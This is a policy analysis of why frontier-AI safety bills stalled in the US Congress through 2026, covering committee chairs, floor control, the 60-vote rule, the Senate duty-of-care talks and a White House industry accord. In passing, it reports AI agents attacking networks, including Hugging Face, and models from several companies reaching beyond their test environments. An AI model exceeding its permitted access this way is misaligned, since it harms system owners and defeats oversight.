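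The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws counts against this claim, because Microsoft and Meta wanted it and the Senate removed it anyway. Its second defeat that autumn is a better test, because Leading the Future had its $100 million by then. The claim also fails as a general rule. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act over the objections of much of Wall Street, a major source of campaign money for both parties, though that took a financial crisis.

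The donors behind "the hand that feeds it" are also no longer united. Donors to Leading the Future and donors to Public First want different laws, so almost anything Congress does about frontier AI will disappoint some of them. Massie could answer that this proves his point, because a law that Anthropic likes is still shaped by an AI company. That version of his claim is easier to defend, but it drops the prediction that Congress will do nothing.

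His explanation fits some of the sponsors. Mitt Romney introduced his testing bill two weeks before he left the Senate, and Josh Hawley is not up for reelection until 2030. But House members normally run every two years, and Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran all put their names on bills with heavy fines less than four months before the midterms.

However, rejecting the moratorium imposed no requirements on the industry. Massie's claim would be hard to defend if Congress passed a binding safety law that donors to both networks had fought, but it has not yet passed one that donors to either network fought.

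## Where each bill stopped

By the end of August 2026, Congress had enacted none of the stand-alone bills on testing, whistleblowers, safety plans or shutdown, and no committee appears to have voted on one. This is typical, since more than nine in ten of all bills in the 119th Congress had also stalled in committee.

### How rarely a bill becomes law

Members introduced 9,581 bills from January through November 2025 and 5,069 from January through August 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2025, 2026). The counts omit December 2025, so the full total was somewhat higher than 14,650. The National Archives' *Public Laws* lists the last law Trump signed before the end of August 2026 as number 102 of this Congress, so fewer than one bill in 140 had become law.

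Most bills never get out of committee. In each chamber, committees had reported (sent on to the full chamber) about 7% of the bills that its members introduced. If the testing bill, the FRONTIER Act, the shutdown bill and the two whistleblower bills each had an independent 7% chance of being reported, there would be about a 70% chance that all five would still be in committee.

This Congress was also unusually slow to pass laws. In March 2026, TribLive used data from the tracking site GovTrack to project that it would pass about 130 laws by the end of the session, the fewest since at least 1973–74. Congress tends to pass more laws late in a session, and by December 3 the total had reached 155.

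Of the 30 laws that the National Archives lists for the 2026 session through August, 25 were no longer than six pages. The other five, three of which were spending laws, took up 927 of the 984 pages. A GovTrack analysis in The Fulcrum found a similar pattern in 2025, when Congress enacted 61 bills under their own names, or 196 counting those it folded into larger laws. A bill had the best chance of passing if it was uncontroversial or became part of a larger bill, and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, S. 2938, was certain to be controversial.

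Still, these averages are easy to match because they include many bills whose sponsors only wanted to take a position. A fairer comparison would use only bills with sponsors in both parties and strong public support, and the AI bills might compare poorly with those.

### The record to the end of August 2026

The table also includes several milder AI bills for comparison.

| Bill | Chamber and committee (chair) | Last step by the end of August 2026 |
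|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (Bill Cassidy) | Referral, May 15, 2025 |
| House version of the whistleblower bill (H.R. 3460) | House | Introduction, May 15, 2025 |
| Rounds's bill for a Pentagon AGI committee (S. 2604) | Senate | Introduction, July 31, 2025; a revised version became law in the defense act on December 18 |
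| SANDBOX Act, Cruz's own AI bill (S. 2750) | Senate Commerce (Ted Cruz) | Referral, September 10, 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (S. 2938) | Senate Commerce (Cruz) | Referral, September 29, 2025 |
| Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law | House Science (Brian Babin) | Unanimous committee approval, June 25, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House Energy and Commerce (Brett Guthrie) and House Science (Babin) | Referral, July 23, 2026 |
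| AI Kill Switch Act | House | Introduction, July 23, 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act, a child safety bill (S. 4407) | Senate Commerce (Cruz) | Committee approval by voice vote, summer 2026 |

In July 2026, Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2938* still listed the referral as the testing bill's latest action. In September, the bill's sponsors were asking congressional leaders for a vote, Solender reported. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after July 23. The Senate whistleblower bill had no recorded committee activity by mid-July, 14 months after Grassley introduced it. None of these bills appears to have had a hearing on its own text.

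The FRONTIER Act and the shutdown bill had been before the House for 39 days, including August, when Congress is usually away, so their lack of progress by then means almost nothing. S. 2938, however, had been pending for 11 months.

The whistleblower bill, which had gone more than 15 months without a markup, is the most informative failure. It required the least of companies and had Senate sponsors from both parties, and Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry resistance to it in June 2025. Since it stalled anyway, strictness is probably not the only reason the other bills did.

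### A chair who does not have to act

A committee chair can stop a bill by not scheduling a hearing or markup, and does not have to give a reason. Cruz's handling of S. 2938 is the best-documented example.

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee 19 days after Cruz released his own AI plan. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* calls the plan a "light-touch regulatory strategy." Cruz's first bill under the plan, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies ask agencies to waive or change federal rules that impede their work. The White House science office would coordinate these requests, and Congress would get regular reports, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025).

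Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to add a federal rule, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, while Cruz wanted to relax the existing ones. That disagreement may be why Cruz never gave their bill a markup, but this is an inference, as he does not appear to have explained it publicly.

Cruz's preference for his own bill cannot fully explain the delay, because the SANDBOX Act had not advanced either. PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act* page listed no committee activity in June 2026, almost nine months after Cruz introduced the bill. Republicans had a 15–13 majority on the committee, so they could have approved it without Democratic votes if they were united. Cruz may have lacked Republican votes, or seen no point in approving a bill that would fail on the floor.

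According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the committee approved three other AI bills at one session: the CHATBOT Act, a youth AI privacy bill and a bill on AI toys. Cruz had worked on the final version of the CHATBOT Act with Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Republican John Curtis of Utah, so he was willing to advance AI safety rules when the subject was children. The treatment of S. 2938 therefore looks more like a choice than the result of a full calendar.

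A more willing chair might not have been enough. Maria Cantwell chaired the same committee in the previous Congress. In November 2023, four Republicans and four Democrats, including sponsors John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, introduced the U.S. Senate's *To provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability* (2023). Cantwell reported the bill on December 18, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a floor vote.

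Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor of S. 2938 in March 2026, but this also changed little. She chairs a subcommittee, while the full committee's chair schedules its markups, and the bill had not advanced four months later.

Under Senate Rule XIV, a senator can keep a new bill out of committee by objecting at the right stage. The bill then goes straight to the calendar, the list of measures ready for the floor. Hawley could have done this with a new copy of S. 2938. But according to the Congressional Record, 403 measures were on the Senate's calendar at the end of August, and the majority leader has the most say over which of them get floor time.

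### Bills in someone else's committee

Grassley could have scheduled a markup of his own whistleblower bill if it had gone to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which he chairs. But it went to the committee that Bill Cassidy chairs, because retaliation against employees is a labor matter. The 22 groups that wrote in support therefore had to persuade Cassidy, as the Judiciary Committee acknowledged when it publicized their letter. There is no public sign that he opposed the bill. He may have put other business first, and the action record would look the same in either case.

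The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees. Energy and Commerce was the lead committee, and Science was to consider the parts in its field for a period that Speaker Mike Johnson would set later. This gave the committees' chairs, Guthrie and Babin, some power each to slow the bill. No dispute between them is on record. Kelley reported that in late August Suhas Subramanyam still hoped for a markup in September.

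Obernolte's bill on CAISI was easier to advance. It concerned an office within NIST, which the Science Committee oversees, and Babin supported it. Obernolte also kept the cost low. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center through fiscal 2032, twice the maximum Congress had allowed the center for 2026. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call. Babin also wanted more money but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill."

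This is the furthest any bill in the table on testing advanced AI got as a standalone bill. The bill imposes no duties on AI companies. Even if the full House passed it, it would probably go next to Cruz's committee, because that committee oversees NIST in the Senate.

### What leaders keep off the floor

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that a majority party's main power is negative agenda control, meaning that its leaders prevent votes on bills that most of their own members would oppose. In House votes since the 19th century, they found that bills often passed against the wishes of most minority-party members but almost never against the wishes of most majority-party members. Because leaders exercise this power by not holding votes, it does not appear directly in roll calls.

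Their theory fits AI fairly well. A vote on the FRONTIER Act would force House Republicans to choose between Trump and a safety requirement that most of the public supports. Johnson said in September that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." The Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso of Wyoming, told Roll Call that he saw no solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote." Both spoke after the period the table covers, but there is little reason to think they were more willing to hold a vote earlier.

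House members can bypass their leaders with a discharge petition. If 218 members sign, they can force a vote on a bill that has been in committee for at least 30 legislative days. They did this in 2025 with the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which The Fulcrum describes as a rare case of the speaker losing control of the floor. The House then passed the act 427–1, so its long delay did not reflect a lack of support. The House whistleblower bill had also been in committee long enough for a petition. But Republicans who sign one openly defy the speaker, and there is no sign that Obernolte and Lieu tried.

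Leaders can also get their way through warnings that never enter the official record. At the June markup of Obernolte's CAISI bill, the committee also considered a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull that bill if she offered an amendment on how data centers affect nearby communities, so she didn't offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate." If Rivas hadn't spoken up, the markup would have appeared free of conflict.

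The record would look much the same whether the bills were neglected or deliberately blocked, and there is some evidence of neglect. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on September 15 had not covered AI regulation in depth, though public alarm was at its height. Thune, by then the majority leader, was working on a new AI bill with Klobuchar, so he did not oppose all AI legislation. But he had not released the bill and wasn't sure it would get "any traction."

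Floor time is also scarce. After 60 senators vote to end debate, the rules allow up to 30 more hours, and a contested bill usually needs two such votes, one to take it up and one to reach final passage. The full 60 hours would be about 9% of the time the Senate spent in session from January through August 2026. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work on election security and the budget and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never acted "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The attack on Hugging Face in July was apparently not enough to make Congress act.

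### Sixty votes and a veto

Keith Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), explained gridlock without giving party leaders any special power. He imagined members lined up from left to right. In the Senate, a bill's supporters have to win over the senator whose vote brings them to 60. If the president vetoes the bill, they have to win over the members who complete a two-thirds majority in each chamber. When one of these pivotal members prefers current policy, it stays in place even if most members want to change it.

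Only two Republican senators, Hawley and Blackburn, had signed on to S. 2938. Even if all 47 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus backed the bill, it would need 13 Republican votes to end debate. Overriding a veto would require 20 Republican senators and, if House Democrats were united, roughly 75 House Republicans.

The 13 Republicans who are easiest to persuade might not be the 13 most moderate, because views on AI companies do not follow the usual left-right spectrum.

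The 60-vote threshold probably affects bills before they reach the floor. Cruz does not formally need Democrats to get a bill through his committee, but when he discussed a possible AI markup in September, he told Roll Call that "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" Cantwell opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, and a chair who expects to need Democratic votes on the floor has a reason to consider her objection. Without a vote, nobody knows whether S. 2938 would have fallen short of 60.

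Trump did not veto any of the bills in the table and does not appear to have formally threatened to, although he publicly opposed new restrictions on American AI companies. Administrations usually save such threats for bills close to a floor vote.

The Congressional Record lists no vetoes from January through November 2025 or from January through August 2026. In late December 2025, however, Trump vetoed two minor bills, one on a Colorado water pipeline and one on a Florida tribe's land. Both had passed Congress easily, yet the House failed to override either veto. Too few House Republicans defied Trump over a water pipeline, so 75 of them seem unlikely to do so over AI testing. Leaders therefore have a good reason not to spend days on a testing bill, though none has publicly cited it.

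### Why provisions in the defense act got through

Mike Rounds introduced his bill to create a Pentagon AGI committee on July 31, 2025. A revised version became law on December 18 without a floor vote of its own.

Including the AGI committee in the defense act removed most of the obstacles. The chairs of the armed services committees want to produce a defense bill every year, so no one had to persuade them to hold a markup. Leaders in both parties make floor time for the bill. To stop the AGI committee at that point, senators who disliked it would have had to block the whole act, or Trump would have had to veto it.

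Even as part of the defense bill, S. 2938 would probably have needed Cruz's agreement, because it would have placed a duty on civilian AI companies, which fall under his committee's jurisdiction.

The provisions that became law were also much milder than the stalled bills, so being part of the defense act doesn't fully explain why they passed. A proposal could get into one chamber's version of that must-pass bill and still not become law, as happened with the GAIN AI Act.

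In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered an amendment to the next defense bill with nearly the same whistleblower protections as S. 1792, which was stuck in Cassidy's committee. If the protections became law that way, S. 1792 probably stalled because of the committee or a lack of floor time rather than a lack of support. Congress had not finished the defense bill by the end of August.

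## September to December 2026 as a test of the explanations

The record through August 2026 doesn't show why the AI bills stalled. In September, public attention to catastrophic risk rose sharply, while the president, the party majorities and the Senate's rules stayed the same. If inattention had been holding the bills back, at least one of them should have advanced.

### Coxon's warning and the first reactions

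Early that month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Other current and former employees of the two companies also spoke publicly.

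Insiders had given similar warnings before, most notably in the 2024 open letter, and the main result in Congress was a whistleblower bill. This time the warning came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so people could connect it with something AI agents had recently done.

Members of Congress reacted within days. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938, their testing bill, arguing that the recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to the country's networks. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. Solender reported that one of its goals was to start work on a federal framework for regulating AI. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the House shutdown bill promoted their existing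 bills.

Most of this required very little of the members. Hawley and Blumenthal had supported S. 2938 for a year, so asking for a vote on it did not commit them to anything new.

### The duty-of-care draft

The talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were more serious, because Thune controls the Senate floor and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. On September 10, Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold expected a "rocky road" for the talks, though the bill was still the most likely vehicle for action that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

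*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described the draft based on interviews with Senate aides and others familiar with the talks. The draft would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

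Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask an AI company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks. If the company's testers found that a new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, for example, the company might send its test results, a description of its filter and a plan for monitoring users. If officials found this inadequate, they could try to keep the model off the market.

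A duty of care is likely to stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because what counts as reasonable can change as the technology does. But companies can't know in advance exactly what it requires. They might argue that doing what their competitors do is enough, but courts do not have to agree. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though radios were not yet standard equipment.

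The power to block a release would go well beyond S. 2938, under which no test result counts as a failure. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If officials could block a release on their own, the model would stay off the market while the company sued. If they first had to persuade a judge, the company might be able to release the model in the meantime.

Much of the public alarm had been about loss of control, but the senators hardly mentioned it when they described their goals. Cruz wrote that he was working on risks "involving biological or nuclear threats." Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test the most powerful models for those dangers and for the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Klobuchar also wanted government experts involved in testing, but did not name particular risks. The draft's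 definition of catastrophic risk may have covered loss of control, but the senators' statements suggest that weapons were still easier to agree on.

### Kennedy asks for unanimous consent

John Kennedy of Louisiana tried a faster route on September 16, when he asked for unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch that the company controls. He thought this was the only realistic option in the near term. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

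Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which was enough to stop the bill. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analyzing prescriptions. A careful definition of "advanced" could answer that objection, but Paul also thought it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor without hearing from the people who work in it.

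Paul had been among the first Republican senators to oppose the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but he objected to even a mild federal safety requirement. This confirms that opposing the moratorium was poor evidence that a senator would support federal rules.

Paul's objection is evidence about only one senator, because once he objected, nobody else had to. Kennedy described wider resistance, saying in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act. He had just tried to get his colleagues' agreement, so he was in a good position to judge, though a senator whose bill has failed may exaggerate the resistance to it.

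Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay. Earlier efforts gave him some reason to think so. Fox News reported that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had met with members and technology executives three years earlier to plan AI legislation, and that Congress had put no guardrails on AI development since. The House's bipartisan task force had also published a long report with 89 recommendations in December 2024.

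### Resistance from Trump and Johnson

On September 14, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax" and compared it to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's ties to Russia. In another post that day, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This is partly true, since the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. But officials had to rely on a law about foreign access, which is poorly suited to a model that is dangerous to everyone.

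Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. His argument against a moratorium applies to Bernie Sanders' proposed pause but not to the duty-of-care draft, the testing bill or the FRONTIER Act.

Johnson also controlled the House schedule. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted him to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. He signaled that the House would not act on AI before the six-week recess, which would last until after Election Day.

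### The order and accord of September 29

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that the Senate negotiations were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I’m frustrated by that," he added.

Later that day, Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed an executive order. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also asked Congress to write the new name into law. The change could confuse anyone reading S. 2938, where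 superintelligence means a system that might escape human control, because the government would now also use the term for ordinary AI such as spam filters.

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of safeguards that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

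- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

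This resembles parts of the FRONTIER Act and goes further in one respect, since the accord at least calls for companies to keep their models out of other people's systems. Subramanyam had wanted to add containment language to the bill. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

But the accord created no new legal requirements. An auditor who found that a company's test environment was insecure would report it to a committee of the company's own board. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would report to the Commerce Department as well.

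The people involved disagreed about what the accord meant for legislation. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start," and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Johnson, who attended, promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

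### What each explanation predicts

There are at least six plausible explanations for why the bills stalled, and they make different predictions about what should have happened that fall.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Inattention | At least the easiest bills move once the public and press are alarmed |
| Lack of time | Bills wait during the campaign and move once members return |
| White House opposition | Most Republicans hold back, however alarmed the public is |
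| Preemption | Bills that leave state laws alone move sooner than bills that override them |
| Industry influence | Congress passes what AI companies accept and drops what they fight |
| Voluntary measures replacing law | Members lose interest after companies make promises |

### Inattention and lack of time

Of the explanations, inattention fits these months worst. The majority leader was personally negotiating a bill and the danger was in the news every day, yet no committee appears to have approved any of the testing, whistleblower, safety-plan or shutdown bills between September and early December. Attention probably helped in smaller ways, by giving Hawley a bigger audience for his September 30 hearing and pushing the White House to obtain the accord. Attention may be necessary to pass a law, but not sufficient.

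Lack of time explains September fairly well. Rozen counted one week in session left before the election for the House and three for the Senate. At its January through August pace, the Senate would be in session for very roughly 60 to 75 hours in those three weeks, and opponents of a contested bill can use up to 60 of them.

However, Congress can act quickly when enough members want to. In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden signed a bipartisan gun law 32 days later. Fifteen Republican senators had voted for it, also in an election year and under the same 60-vote rule. Solender lists it among several laws that Congress passed after crises.

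The comparison is a bit unfair to the senators working on AI. Congress had argued about guns for decades, so members knew the options, whereas Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were still deciding how the central power in their proposal would work. But the bigger difference is probably that Biden wanted a gun law and the Senate leaders of both parties supported it.

Lack of time also can't explain why S. 2938 made no progress in the 11 months before September. The safety bills still didn't advance when members returned after the election, but this isn't decisive evidence against the lack-of-time explanation, because the lame-duck session is short and the annual defense bill was unfinished.

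### White House opposition and preemption

Trump's opposition fits most of what happened. Johnson agreed with him on self-regulation, and Kennedy found little interest in acting among Republican senators. The contrast with 2022 also supports this explanation, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

But Trump's posts did not end the Senate talks immediately. A day after the "hoax" post, Thune told reporters that he was still working with Klobuchar on what he considered the right approach. When the talks stalled two weeks later, Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties, though a Republican chair would rather blame that than the president.

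The dispute over state laws is the best-documented obstacle to that bill. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. On September 16, ARI and its allies warned senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, but Klobuchar would have found it hard to persuade other Democrats to support the bill if Cantwell called it too weak.

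Preemption fails as a general explanation, though. S. 2938 and the whistleblower bill do not override state AI laws, and neither advanced. The reasons Paul gave for objecting to Kennedy's bill, that it was too broad and too rushed, were unrelated to state laws.

Democrats also generally wanted stricter federal rules than Republicans did, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found members "all over the map," even within their own parties.

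The effects of White House opposition and preemption on the Senate talks can't be separated in this episode. Cantwell's objection depended on how strong the federal standard was, and Republicans needed a standard that Trump would sign. Trump may therefore have caused the disagreement without commenting on the draft, by limiting what Thune and Cruz could offer in exchange for overriding state laws. But Cruz might have offered no more under a president willing to sign a stronger standard, because he had favored light regulation and preemption since at least May 2025.

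Successive drafts would help settle this, but the negotiators do not appear to have published any. If the federal standard became weaker after September 14, that would suggest Trump's influence. It would be even stronger evidence if Democrats accepted a text and Thune still kept it off the floor.

### Industry influence and voluntary promises

Events in September 2026 considerably weaken the simplest version of the industry explanation, which is that AI companies opposed any regulation and Congress obeyed. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described technology leaders as urgently warning about AI's dangers while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked stock prospectus, according to Basu.

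But an executive's call for regulation commits the company to about as little as a speech commits a senator. The company can still lobby against a particular fine, audit or power to block a model. One of Rozen's sources was a lobbyist involved in the negotiations, so at least one outside interest had access to the talks. Rozen doesn't name the lobbyist's client, which could have been an AI company, a safety group or someone else.

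The accord doesn't settle the matter either. The companies got an agreement with no penalties, which is what an influential industry would want, but a president who disliked regulation might have offered the same terms without any lobbying.

The accord's timing counts against the idea that voluntary promises stalled the Senate bill, because Everett and Gold reported the standstill early on September 29, hours before the signing. But Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, so senators knew something was coming and may have decided to wait for it.

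The accord might matter more later. Members who don't want to vote for a law can point to it instead. But voluntary standards can also make a law easier to write. Thom Tillis, who wanted the industry to start by regulating itself, told Roll Call that Congress "could codify some of" the resulting rules. If Congress enacted a duty of care, officials could use the four layers as a starting point for judging what was reasonable. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and issued his executive order that October, but Congress never turned either into law.

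### After the election

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but Republicans keep their majorities until the new Congress begins in January. Cruz had left open the possibility of a markup during the lame-duck session. By early December there was no public sign that he had scheduled one or that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced their bill.

The election made the lame-duck session the last chance for Republicans who want to override state laws to do it with their own chairs and floor leaders in charge, and it gave Democrats more reason to wait. Lori Trahan's November revisions to the FRONTIER Act would let states go further than the federal rules. That might win back Democrats and safety groups that disliked the July version, but it gives Jay Obernolte much less of the national uniformity he wanted.

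*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress in early October, despite their warm welcome at the White House. A company that expects stricter rules in 2027 has a reason to accept a moderate bill in December 2026, particularly one that overrides state laws. If any companies pushed for such a deal, their efforts had not produced a bill by early December.

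Democrats could also create new committees on AI. In September, Ted Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders to set up a bipartisan select committee if the party won the House. The House could create one by majority vote, without the Senate or the president. The committee could handle in one place a subject now divided among Energy and Commerce, Science and other committees. But select committees often can't approve bills. The House's China committee, for example, can hold hearings and make recommendations but has to leave legislation to the regular committees.

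Members have also proposed a joint committee of both chambers, which would need the Senate's agreement and would probably have the same limitation. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has even less formal power, because a caucus is a voluntary group of members that can build support for a bill but cannot mark one up. The caucus might be most useful for finding Republican cosponsors, which the testing bill badly needs.

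Control of the regular committees matters more. Cantwell would normally become chair of Senate Commerce, and Democrats would also lead the committees that received the whistleblower bill and the FRONTIER Act. When sponsors reintroduce their bills in January, a reluctant Republican chair will no longer be able to block those bills. Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto what they pass.

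The change in control of the congressional agenda should provide a better test than September did, because the president will stay the same. If the new chairs approve strong bills and most Republicans block them or Trump vetoes them, White House opposition and disagreement between the parties will look like the main obstacles. If the new chairs don't hold markups even though the public is still worried, Democrats won't be able to blame Cruz or Johnson, and industry influence and divisions among Democrats will become much more plausible explanations.
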